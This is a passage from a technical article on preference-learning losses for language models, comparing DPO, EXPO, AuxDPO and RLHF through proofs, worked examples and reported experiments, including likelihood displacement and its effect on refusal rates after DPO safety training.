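With two responses, the regression loss guarantees more than the criterion requires. On every prompt, it shrinks the distance between the policy's preference and the population's to a fraction $\lambda$ of its starting value. In the earlier case, 70% of people prefer the first response. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a reference probability of 0.70 for that response stays at 0.70, one of 0.65 rises to 0.69, and one of 0.30 rises to 0.62. A DPO run that raised 0.30 to 0.62 would also raise 0.70 to 0.90.

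The compositional loss also moves the policy towards $\pi^* = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4)$ on Hu and colleagues' own bad prompt, where the older losses all moved it away. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the policy goes from the reference $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$ to about $(0.43, 0.20, 0.37)$.

### Limits of the guarantees

These proofs use the population's preferences, but with one label per pair, the regression loss at $\lambda = 0.2$ moves the good reference from 0.70 to 0.94 if the label favours the popular response and to 0.14 otherwise. The average over possible labels is still 0.70, but no individual prompt stays at that value. Preservation on ordinary datasets therefore depends on the network averaging over similar prompts instead of fitting each label.

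The two losses also differ on responses that annotators never compared. The regression loss depends only on the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's, so, as with DPO, the winner and loser can lose nearly all their probability to other text without changing the loss. The full KL term in the compositional loss prevents this. If annotators compare A with B and never see C, minimising the compositional loss leaves C at exactly its reference probability of 0.2 for any $\lambda$.

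That protection weakens when the KL term is estimated from few samples. In their 2024 experiments, Hu and colleagues used one response per prompt, sampled from the reference policy before training. Suppose this response is neither the winner nor the loser, and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. The loss then tends to zero as the sampled response's probability approaches one, provided the loser's probability vanishes faster than the winner's. This solution is again degenerate, although training for one pass over the data may stop far from it.

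The figure of 0.976 also depends on the prompt having only two responses. If the two responses together have only 1% of the reference's probability, split evenly, the compositional loss at $\lambda = 0.05$ leaves the loser 0.025% of the pair's total instead of 2.4%. Two long texts have almost none of the reference's probability, so the KL term barely limits the ratio between them. However, the KL term does keep their combined probability at its reference value, which DPO does not.

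### How much of EXPO is new

The compositional loss's preference term is a familiar one. It can be rewritten as

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big),$$

which is the DPO loss with $\lambda = 1$ and a uniform reference. A uniform reference gives both responses the same probability and so cancels, a simplification that *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) also uses. DPO recovers $\pi^*$ in exactly this case. EXPO keeps the preference term in that form and leaves the real reference to a separate regulariser.

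Before EXPO, Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023) had already separated the preference term from the regulariser in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*. They noticed that DPO's loss does not determine the pair's combined probability, and concluded that the regulariser must act outside the preference pairs. They used the same direction of KL divergence as EXPO, estimated on the reference policy's training data. But their preference term maximises the implied preference for the winner, not its logarithm. Its expected value, $p^* p_\theta + (1-p^*)(1-p_\theta)$, is linear in $p_\theta$, so as the regulariser weakens, any majority pushes the policy all the way to the more popular response, and the method fails strong interpolation.

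*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) came closer. Its preference term raises both probabilities to a power $\alpha$, and is the same as EXPO's when $\alpha = 1$. The paper proves that, under the Bradley–Terry model and with data on every pair, this term's only stationary point is its minimiser, which is proportional to $e^{r^*/\alpha}$. The regulariser is the KL divergence in RLHF's direction, estimated on batches of the policy's own responses. Hu and colleagues' arguments also apply to this loss when $\alpha = 1$, so it then meets both criteria.

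CPO also has a similar structure, but its second term raises the winner's log-probability and does not use the reference (*Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, 2024). Hu and colleagues add the regression loss to this line of work and prove that their losses meet criteria that the quasi-convex family cannot.

### Long responses and saturated preferences

Hu and colleagues consider the regression loss's bounded scale an advantage over IPO, whose squared error contains unbounded log-ratios and can therefore produce unstable gradients. The bound may be a disadvantage on long texts. Neither of their papers tests this, so what follows is an inference from the formulas.

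If each token multiplies a response's probability by $e^{-1}$ on average, a response 50 tokens longer than another is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times less probable. The implied preference is then 0 or 1 to more than twenty decimal places, regardless of which text people prefer or how strongly.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the winner's log-probability up relative to the loser's at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference, for different values of $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$.

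| Starting difference | DPO, $\lambda = 0.1$ | EXPO, preference term | EXPO, regression, $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.05 | 1.00 | $3 \times 10^{-22}$ |
| −5 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.00007 |
| 50 | 0.05 | $2 \times 10^{-22}$ | below $10^{-40}$ |

At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight because the reference's ratio cancels the policy's. The regression loss gives a pair almost no weight unless the two responses are about equally probable under the reference. The compositional loss gives heavy weight to pairs whose winner is improbable under the reference, often because the winner is longer, and very little to the rest.

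Such differences occur, for example, in the pairs that Xiao and colleagues sampled from Llama-2-7B. *ExPO* (2025), which presents an unrelated method for training models to reason, reports another case, in which expert-written solutions are typically far less probable under the model than its own losing attempts. Training with these solutions as winners reached a low loss but gave poor results, so the method instead uses explanations that the model generates from the correct answer.

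By the same arithmetic, the preservation criterion may apply to few prompts when responses are long. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, $\pi^*$ requires their log-probabilities to differ by 0.85. A reference model for which they differ by 50 is far from $\pi^*$ on that prompt, even if its typical answers are excellent, so the prompt does not count as good in the formal sense.

One remedy would be to divide each log-probability by the response's length, which Hu and colleagues mention as a possible later addition. The implied preference would then no longer equal the policy's actual chance of producing one response rather than the other, and the proofs would need reworking. The regression loss improved real models despite saturation, so enough pairs must have given it a usable signal.

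### Trials on real preference data

Hu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and on IMDb film reviews. On the Anthropic data, they trained the reference model for two passes on the winning responses, then trained with each preference loss for one pass. GPT-4 compared each model's response with the dataset's winning response, judging both helpfulness and harmlessness. Both EXPO losses had higher win rates than DPO and IPO on the two datasets. On the Anthropic data, the EXPO losses also beat SimPO and KTO, two methods outside the quasi-convex family.

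The different $\lambda$ settings make the size of the advantage hard to judge. DPO and IPO used $\lambda = 0.1$ on both datasets, while the regression loss used 0.2 on one and 0.01 on the other. On the Anthropic data, raising the regression loss's $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.5 made little difference.

Hu and colleagues also measured how varied the responses to the Anthropic prompts were, sampling 25 per prompt. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of those responses overlaps, so a lower score means more variety. The last two columns give the share of words, and of two-word sequences, that are distinct.

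| Method | Entropy per token | Self-BLEU | Distinct words | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.033 | 0.93 | 0.018 | 0.29 |
| EXPO, compositional | 0.036 | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.35 |
| EXPO, regression | 0.035 | 0.88 | 0.023 | 0.33 |

EXPO's answers are more varied on every measure, but the differences are much smaller than the gap the theory describes between $\pi^*$ and a policy with only one answer. DPO had evidently not collapsed after one pass. The comparison leaves out the reference model, so it does not measure how much of that model's variety each method preserved.

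The largest test used Llama 3 8B, trained on the UltraFeedback preference data. In AlpacaEval 2, a model answers 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares the answers with its own. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Method | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| DPO | 14.6 | 16.7 |
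| EXPO, regression | 14.6 | 20.3 |

This comparison is fairer to the older methods, because DPO and IPO used the best settings from an earlier study. EXPO and DPO have the same raw win rate, so EXPO's advantage comes entirely from the adjustment for length, and its answers were probably shorter. With 805 questions, a win rate near 15% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. The 3.6-point gap is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of questions alone, but Hu and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs. They also do not report a result for the compositional loss on this test.

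None of these trials shows that meeting the formal criteria caused the gains. As in the three-response example, a policy that reached $\pi^*$ should have a lower win rate than one that always gave the most popular response. If EXPO wins more comparisons than DPO, the cause is more likely to be how it weights pairs during training, or response length, than a policy closer to $\pi^*$.

There seems to be no published independent replication. In a University of North Carolina course report, *From Implicit Rewards to Explicit Objectives for Human Preference Alignment*, Kim, Sakanaveeti and Dimou interpret the published plots without rerunning the experiments. They find the results supportive, but caution that GPT-4 may be a biased judge, that the Bradley–Terry model only approximates human preferences, and that the synthetic tests are deliberately simple.

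## Whether DPO still matches RLHF when training is constrained

The claim that DPO solves the RLHF problem rests on a derivation that assumes the policy can be any probability distribution. In practice, the policy is limited by the network's finite number of parameters, which all prompts share, and by early stopping or weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Hu and colleagues represent such limits by a constraint set $\mathcal{S}$, which contains the policies that training can reach. Their third requirement is that the justification for a loss should still hold when the policy must lie in $\mathcal{S}$. This requirement concerns the argument for using a loss, unlike interpolation and preservation, which are properties of the loss's minimiser.

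### Two objectives that share only their unconstrained minimum

Hu and colleagues prove that, for some constraint sets $\mathcal{S}$, the best policy in $\mathcal{S}$ under the RLHF objective differs from the best one under DPO, even if RLHF uses the true rewards. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) develops this point.

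The proof uses a prompt with two responses that are equally likely under the reference, and sets $\lambda = 1$. The RLHF optimum is then $\pi^*$, and up to constants the two losses are

$$\ell_{\text{RLHF}} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \ell_{\text{DPO}} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

Both are zero at $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$ and positive elsewhere, so without constraints they have the same minimiser. They penalise errors differently, so their minimisers can differ when the constraints exclude $\pi^*$.

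DPO and RLHF still match when the only constraint is a cap on one probability. If $\pi^*$ gives the first response 0.7 and the policy cannot exceed 0.6, both methods give it 0.6. They can differ when parameters are shared. For example, a network might be unable to distinguish two yes-or-no questions, so it must give "yes" the same probability on both. On one question 99% of people prefer "yes", and on the other 30% do. DPO averages the two shares and gives "yes" a probability of 64.5%. RLHF averages the two reward differences, 4.6 in favour of "yes" and 0.85 against it, and gives "yes" a probability of 87%.

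With more than two responses, the usual intuition is that the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_\theta)$, heavily penalises a policy for missing responses the target often gives, while the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$, penalises it for giving responses the target rarely gives. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) had already made this comparison in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, where they argued that a limited policy trained with DPO spreads its probability over all the good responses and whatever lies between them, while one trained with RLHF concentrates on some of the good ones.

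For example, let $\pi^* = (0.495, 0.01, 0.495)$, so that people like A and C equally and strongly dislike B. The reference is uniform, $\lambda = 1$, and training can reach only two policies. DPO compares responses in pairs, so with three responses its loss is no longer exactly the forward divergence, but here minimising either one selects the same policy.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Reverse KL (RLHF) | Forward KL | DPO loss above its minimum |
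|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.59 | 0.74 |

DPO picks the policy that gives the disliked response a third of the time. RLHF picks the one that nearly always answers A.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the equivalence also fails when the reference is so poor that the RLHF optimum favours the rejected response. But without constraints, DPO and RLHF still have the same minimiser in that case.

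### The weight-decay test

Hu and colleagues checked the theorem on their three-response example with $\lambda = 0.1$. They trained one policy with RLHF, using the true rewards, and another with DPO, adding the same penalty $\alpha\|\pi_\theta\|^2$ to both losses. The distance between the two policies was negligible at $\alpha = 0$ and grew considerably as $\alpha$ increased.

The result confirms that the two methods can diverge, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because the same $\alpha$ constrains losses on different scales by different amounts. Consider an example with two responses, one of which is preferred 90% of the time, a uniform reference policy, $\lambda = 1$, and a penalty equal to the sum of squared probabilities, weighted by $\alpha = 1$. RLHF gives the preferred response a probability of 0.76, and DPO gives it 0.72. Doubling the DPO loss, which would change nothing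 without the penalty, raises the probability from 0.72 to 0.80, a larger change than switching from RLHF to DPO makes.

Developers rely on early stopping to keep DPO away from its degenerate minimum, but early stopping is itself a constraint, and the theorem shows that DPO's equivalence with RLHF can fail under it. Hu and colleagues accept that DPO works in practice, but conclude that its success cannot simply be credited to its link with RLHF.

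EXPO meets this requirement because its derivation does not involve RLHF. The requirement is easy to meet, and EXPO's other guarantees do not hold when training is constrained either. On the two questions that the network cannot distinguish, both EXPO losses also converge to 64.5% as $\lambda$ tends to zero, although $\pi^*$ is 99% on one question and 30% on the other.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

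Limited capacity is a constraint that no change to the training schedule removes. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does under it. A network with few parameters can produce only some of the possible implicit rewards $\lambda\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Averaged over the population's labels, the DPO loss is, up to a constant,

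$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n(y_1, y_2)\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y_1 \succ y_2) \,\|\, p_\theta(y_1 \succ y_2)\big),$$

where $n$ counts how often each pair appears and $p_\theta$ is the preference that the implicit reward predicts. DPO therefore looks for the expressible reward that best predicts the labels. If the true reward is expressible, the sum can reach zero and the counts do not matter. Otherwise DPO has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the counts decide the outcome.

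Their counterexample has three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a uniform reference, and a policy with one parameter $\theta$. The probabilities of the best, middle and worst responses are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. A good policy needs a negative $\theta$. But the middle response is more likely than the worst only when $\theta$ is positive, which lowers the probability of the best response. If most of the data compare the middle response with the worst, DPO produces a positive $\theta$.

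Gopalan and colleagues prove the failure for large $\lambda$. Solving the example exactly at $\lambda = 1$ gives the same picture:

| Method | Best | Middle | Worst | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO, middle–worst pairs ten times as common | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

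In the last row, DPO reverses the order of the best and middle responses and lowers the expected reward below the reference policy's. RLHF with the true rewards cannot lower it below that level if the policy class includes the reference, because RLHF moves away from the reference only if the expected reward rises by at least as much as the penalty.

More data would not help, since the calculation already uses the population's exact preferences and the exact minimum. The Bradley–Terry model also holds, and the reference gives each response a probability of one third. But the failure does require unbalanced data. If the other two pairs are equally common, the order reverses only when the middle–worst pair appears more than about 3.6 times as often as each of them. Pairs drawn from this uniform reference would be balanced, and DPO would then do worse than RLHF but still improve on the reference.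 Public preference datasets often contain responses from other models, so their pairs may not be balanced.

### AuxDPO

The correction that Gopalan and colleagues propose starts from what RLHF does with a reward it cannot fully express. Near the reference, the change in parameters depends on the reward only through

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big].$$

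Adding an offset $\delta(y)$ to the reward leaves RLHF's solution unchanged if this expectation is zero with $\delta$ in place of $r$. AuxDPO adds such offsets to the implicit rewards in the DPO loss and trains them together with the policy. The offsets absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express, so that part no longer distorts $\theta$.

In the counterexample, the condition requires the best and middle responses to have the same offset. The augmented reward can then match all the true reward differences, but only at $\theta = -1/(2\lambda)$, regardless of the pair counts. At $\lambda = 1$, this gives an expected reward of 1.20. RLHF achieves 1.42 with $\theta$ at about $-1$, about twice as far from the reference. AuxDPO is guaranteed to match RLHF only for large $\lambda$, where both policies stay close to the reference, but developers often use values near 0.1.

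The practical version also departs from the theory when the model is large. It gives each training response its own offset and enforces the condition approximately, batch by batch. A large network has far more parameters than a batch has responses, so the gradients are usually linearly independent and only offsets of zero satisfy the condition exactly. Gopalan and colleagues avoid that solution by forcing the offsets to stay above a minimum size, so the offsets no longer do what the theory describes.

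AuxDPO nevertheless outperformed DPO in tests. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the UltraFeedback preference data, then measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. Accuracy was 25.4% before preference training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The gap between DPO and AuxDPO was smaller with training on MMLU-Pro questions themselves, at 46.6% for DPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO.

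### Contextual preference accuracy

Gopalan and colleagues assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the policy has limited capacity. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) study the case where the Bradley–Terry model fails, and separate the resulting error from the error due to limited capacity. They measure success by contextual preference accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is higher under the policy than under the reference. Comparisons where the ratio is unchanged count as half.

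A low DPO loss guarantees a high accuracy. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the policy's expected loss, $P$ its accuracy, and $\mathcal{L}^*$ and $P^*$ are the best values that any predictor of the labels could achieve, then

$$P^* - P \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)}.$$

An excess loss of 0.005, for example, costs at most 10 percentage points of accuracy.

DPO cannot always bring the excess loss to zero because, as in the Bradley–Terry model, its predicted log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. For the preferences it is fitted to, this sum can differ from zero, and Wills and colleagues call its average square the triangle-curl. They prove that the smallest achievable excess loss is at most one twenty-fourth of the triangle-curl plus a capacity term that shrinks as the network grows. If the triangle-curl is nonzero, preference probabilities stay away from 0 and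 1, and the implicit rewards are bounded, the excess loss also has a positive lower bound for networks of any size.

The bound can be loose. Suppose people prefer A to B at odds of 2 to 1, and both B to C and A to C at 3 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model would require 6 to 1 for A over C. If the three responses are equally common, the triangle-curl is about 0.11 and the bound allows a loss of up to 9 percentage points of accuracy. The best Bradley–Terry fit still ranks all three pairs correctly, so it loses no accuracy.

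Wills and colleagues do not present contextual preference accuracy as a measure of response quality. A policy can score well while assigning the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, or while both responses lose probability. The measure also conflicts with preservation, because on the earlier good prompt with a 70% majority, a policy that stays at the reference scores 0.5 and one that overshoots scores 0.7.

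### Other reasons for DPO to work

DPO does not need its link with RLHF in order to be a good loss. Hu and colleagues make this point themselves by deriving DPO a second way. Up to a constant, the loss on a pair is

$$\log\left(\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right]^\lambda + \left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right]^\lambda\right).$$

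The same expression results from treating the square roots of the two terms as draws from a zero-mean Gaussian with unknown variance, then choosing the best variance for each pair. Nobody thinks preferences work this way, but the derivation holds under any constraint. Kong and colleagues connect its result to penalties from signal processing that adapt to the noise level.

This weakens the third requirement as a test of losses. DPO fails it when derived from RLHF but passes when the same formula is derived from the Gaussian model. The requirement shows that one argument for DPO is incomplete, but experiments are needed to determine whether DPO trains good models under realistic constraints.

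### RLHF with a limited reward model

The comparisons so far gave RLHF the true rewards, which no developer has. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO when the reward model, the policy or both may be limited. It assumes unlimited data, exact optimisation and pairs sampled from the reference policy, and scores each trained policy by the RLHF objective with the true reward.

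| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

If neither model is adequate and the reward model can express exactly the rewards implicit in the policy class, the two methods again give the same result. In the counterexample above, RLHF does better only because its reward model is richer. A reward model limited to the same one-parameter family would fit the lopsided data in the same way, and RLHF would then reverse the two responses just as DPO did.

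Shi, Song and colleagues tested these cases with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. Their version of DPO was online, meaning it collected new comparisons on the policy's own responses. RLHF did better with the weak policy and the perfect reward. DPO did better with the strong policy and the weak reward, and also when both were weak, which they attribute to a particularly poor reward model. Each result comes from only three runs of a small model.

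It is not obvious which case is typical. Reward models are sometimes much smaller than the policy; OpenAI's early RLHF work paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. But the reward model's task is easier, because it scores a finished response, whereas a policy must choose each token according to the rewards of all the ways the text might continue. Shi, Song and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons and found that the explicit reward model gained an advantage over DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell.

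### Whether larger models escape the problem

If a network were flexible enough to express nearly any reward, the capacity errors would disappear. Gopalan and colleagues provide some evidence for this. When they varied the share of trainable parameters from 25% to 100%, accuracy generally rose with the share but levelled off after 75%. AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, but it also did better when all parameters were trainable. Either capacity still matters at 8 billion parameters or AuxDPO helps for some other reason, and the experiment does not show which.

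The theory gives little assurance that a network of practical size is large enough. In Wills and colleagues' bound, the capacity term shrinks as the product of the network's depth and width grows, but very slowly when the input has many dimensions. For an input of 1,000 numbers, halving the term could require multiplying that product by $2^{250}$, even if the score varies smoothly with the input. Real networks presumably do far better than this worst case, but the bound does not show by how much.

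Increasing model size also doesn't remove the other constraints. Developers stop training early at every model size, and a larger model may depend on this even more because it can fit individual labels more closely.

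## Whether preferred responses keep their probability

Because the same parameters determine the probabilities of many responses, an update meant to separate two of them can make both less likely. During DPO training, the gap in log-probability between winner and loser often widens while the winner becomes less probable than it was under the reference. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. They say it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the winners' average log-probability. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the winner, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

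### How both responses can lose probability

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ with respect to the network's parameters. A small step on the DPO loss for one pair moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. To first order, the log-probabilities then change by

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) = s\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = s\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big),$$

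where $s$ is the learning rate times $\lambda\,\sigma(-\lambda h_\theta)$. The gap between them grows by $s\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. The winner nevertheless loses probability whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, a condition that Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*.

With $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$, for example, the winner's log-probability falls by $s$ and the loser's by $3s$, so the gap between the log-probabilities widens by $2s$. The difference between the probabilities themselves can still shrink. If the winner starts at 0.4 and the loser at 0.1, the winner's probability falls by $0.4s$ and the loser's by only $0.3s$. This contradicts Jian and colleagues, who also state that this difference cannot shrink.

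Displacement on a single pair requires shared parameters. If each response has its own parameter and a softmax turns these into probabilities, the winner's log-probability changes by $s(1 - \pi_w + \pi_l)$, where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the two current probabilities. This change is always positive, so the winner becomes more probable. The degenerate minima that Fisch and colleagues described are therefore only part of the explanation. They explain why the DPO loss permits the winner to become very improbable, and the gradients explain why training can go in that direction from the first step.

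Choosing a different loss curve does not change the direction of that first step. When the policy equals the reference, every smooth loss in the quasi-convex family has a gradient proportional to $g_w - g_l$, with the same constant for every pair. The first steps of DPO, IPO and $f$-DPO therefore differ only in length. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO as well as DPO.

### Similar pairs and lost refusals

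Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in the simplest setting they could find. They trained on one prompt at a time. Each prompt was a statement, and the model replied with one token to say whether it agreed. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred response's probability during DPO training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference | Winner's probability | Tokens that gained |
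|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | another form of "No", but also "Yes" |

The largest drop in the table is harmless because "yes" means the same as "Yes". In the last row, training a model to prefer one negative answer to another made it more likely to agree.

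This can happen because of how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a hidden vector, and a token's score is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. Training on a pair moves the hidden vector in the direction of the winner's token vector minus the loser's, so whatever the two vectors share cancels.

Suppose the first coordinate of a token vector measures agreement and the second how common the word is, with "Yes" at $(1, 1)$, "No" at $(-1, 1)$ and "Never" at $(-2, 0)$. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector along $(1, 1)$. Each unit of movement adds 2 to the score of "Yes", leaves the score of "No" unchanged and subtracts 2 from the score of "Never". If "No" starts with probability 0.80 and the other two with 0.10 each, then after 1.5 units "No" has probability 0.28, "Never" 0.002 and "Yes" 0.71.

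For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the winner, and $H_l$ the same sum for the loser. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This has the same form as the condition on gradients, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. It is an approximation because the exact expression weights each product of hidden vectors by a coefficient between −2 and 2, while the score sets every coefficient to one.

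They tested the score on UltraFeedback by training models on subsets of 512 pairs chosen by their CHES rank. The winners' log-probabilities fell more in subsets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring subset. Neither the edit distance between the two texts nor the similarity of their final hidden vectors predicted displacement. In high-scoring pairs, the loser was often longer than the winner. Nearly all the inner products between hidden vectors are positive, so a longer loser adds more positive terms to the score.

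The most serious consequence was that safety training made models refuse fewer unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from a model that already refused most of them, labelled refusals as preferred, and trained with DPO. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The falls on test prompts were similar. The data did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the falls.

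Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. This remedy is costly when labels are expensive, because it discards at least 85% of the pairs. Training on a separate set of more varied, human-labelled responses also avoided the problem, which suggests that developers can prevent it when they collect the data.

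### Why losers fall further than winners rise

In ordinary DPO runs, losers usually fall much further than winners rise. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, attribute this to the gradient with respect to the two probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{DPO}}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\partial \ell_{\text{DPO}}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} = -\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}.$$

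As the rejected response becomes less probable, the gradient on its probability grows relative to the gradient on the preferred response's probability. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes a method for making rejected responses less probable, and that the preferred response then becomes less probable too because the two share tokens and patterns. They contrast this with reward models, where the two responses' scores receive equal and opposite gradients.

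The contrast is weaker than it looks, because DPO's gradients with respect to log-probabilities are also equal and opposite, and a network does not adjust probabilities directly. A simpler reason for the asymmetry is that a probability cannot rise above one but can shrink by any factor. Suppose winner and loser both start at 12% and each response has its own parameter. The winner's probability never falls in this case. When the gap $h_\theta$ reaches 6, it has risen about sixfold, to 76%, while the loser's has fallen about 64-fold, to 0.2%.

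In a small network with four prompts and ten responses, Yan and colleagues found that the average probability of preferred responses first rose and then declined over many training passes, while responses outside the data became more probable. The problem was mildest when both responses in each pair started with a high probability, as they would if the model had generated them.

Their tests on mathematics partly support this. The table shows the share of answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two sets of problems.

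| Training pairs | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Both responses from the model | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Only the loser from the model | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Only the winner from the model | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Neither from the model | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Using the model's own responses worked best at both model sizes. But for the larger model, pairs with neither response from the model worked second best, which the theory does not predict.

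Yan and colleagues also tried Flex-DPO, which uses separate coefficients, $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$, for the log-ratios of the winner and the loser, so that lowering $\lambda_l$ weakens the push on the loser. In a poetry-writing task with $\lambda_w = 0.1$, results stopped improving consistently once $\lambda_l$ fell below about 0.08. They suspect that with a very small $\lambda_l$, the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the winners.

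### Two conditions on the divergence

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, looked for a remedy in the penalty instead. Wang and colleagues had required $f$, the function that generates the divergence in $f$-DPO, to be convex. Pipano and colleagues show that convexity is unnecessary and propose two other conditions.

They call $f$ DPO-inducing if substituting the optimal policy into the Bradley–Terry model gives the $f$-DPO loss. If $f'(t)$ has a limit as $t$ tends to zero, $f$ is DPO-inducing exactly when that limit is minus infinity. As in Wang and colleagues' derivation, the optimal policy must give every response some probability. If the limit is finite, a large enough difference in rewards can make it optimal to give a response no probability. This can't happen when the limit is minus infinity, because giving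 that response a tiny probability always reduces the penalty by more than it lowers the expected reward.

The second condition, displacement resistance, requires the minimum of $f$ to lie at 1 or above. It comes from two lemmas about a modified RLHF problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses that appear in the data:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda \sum_{y \in S_x} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right).$$

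Here $S_x$ is the set of responses to prompt $x$ in the preference data, usually just two.

**Lemma 1.** This problem leads to the same $f$-DPO loss as the original one. At an optimum of either problem, $r - \lambda f'(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is equal for the winner and the loser, and the loss is derived from this equality alone. A developer who minimises the loss therefore cannot tell whether the solution corresponds to a penalty on all responses or only on those in the data.

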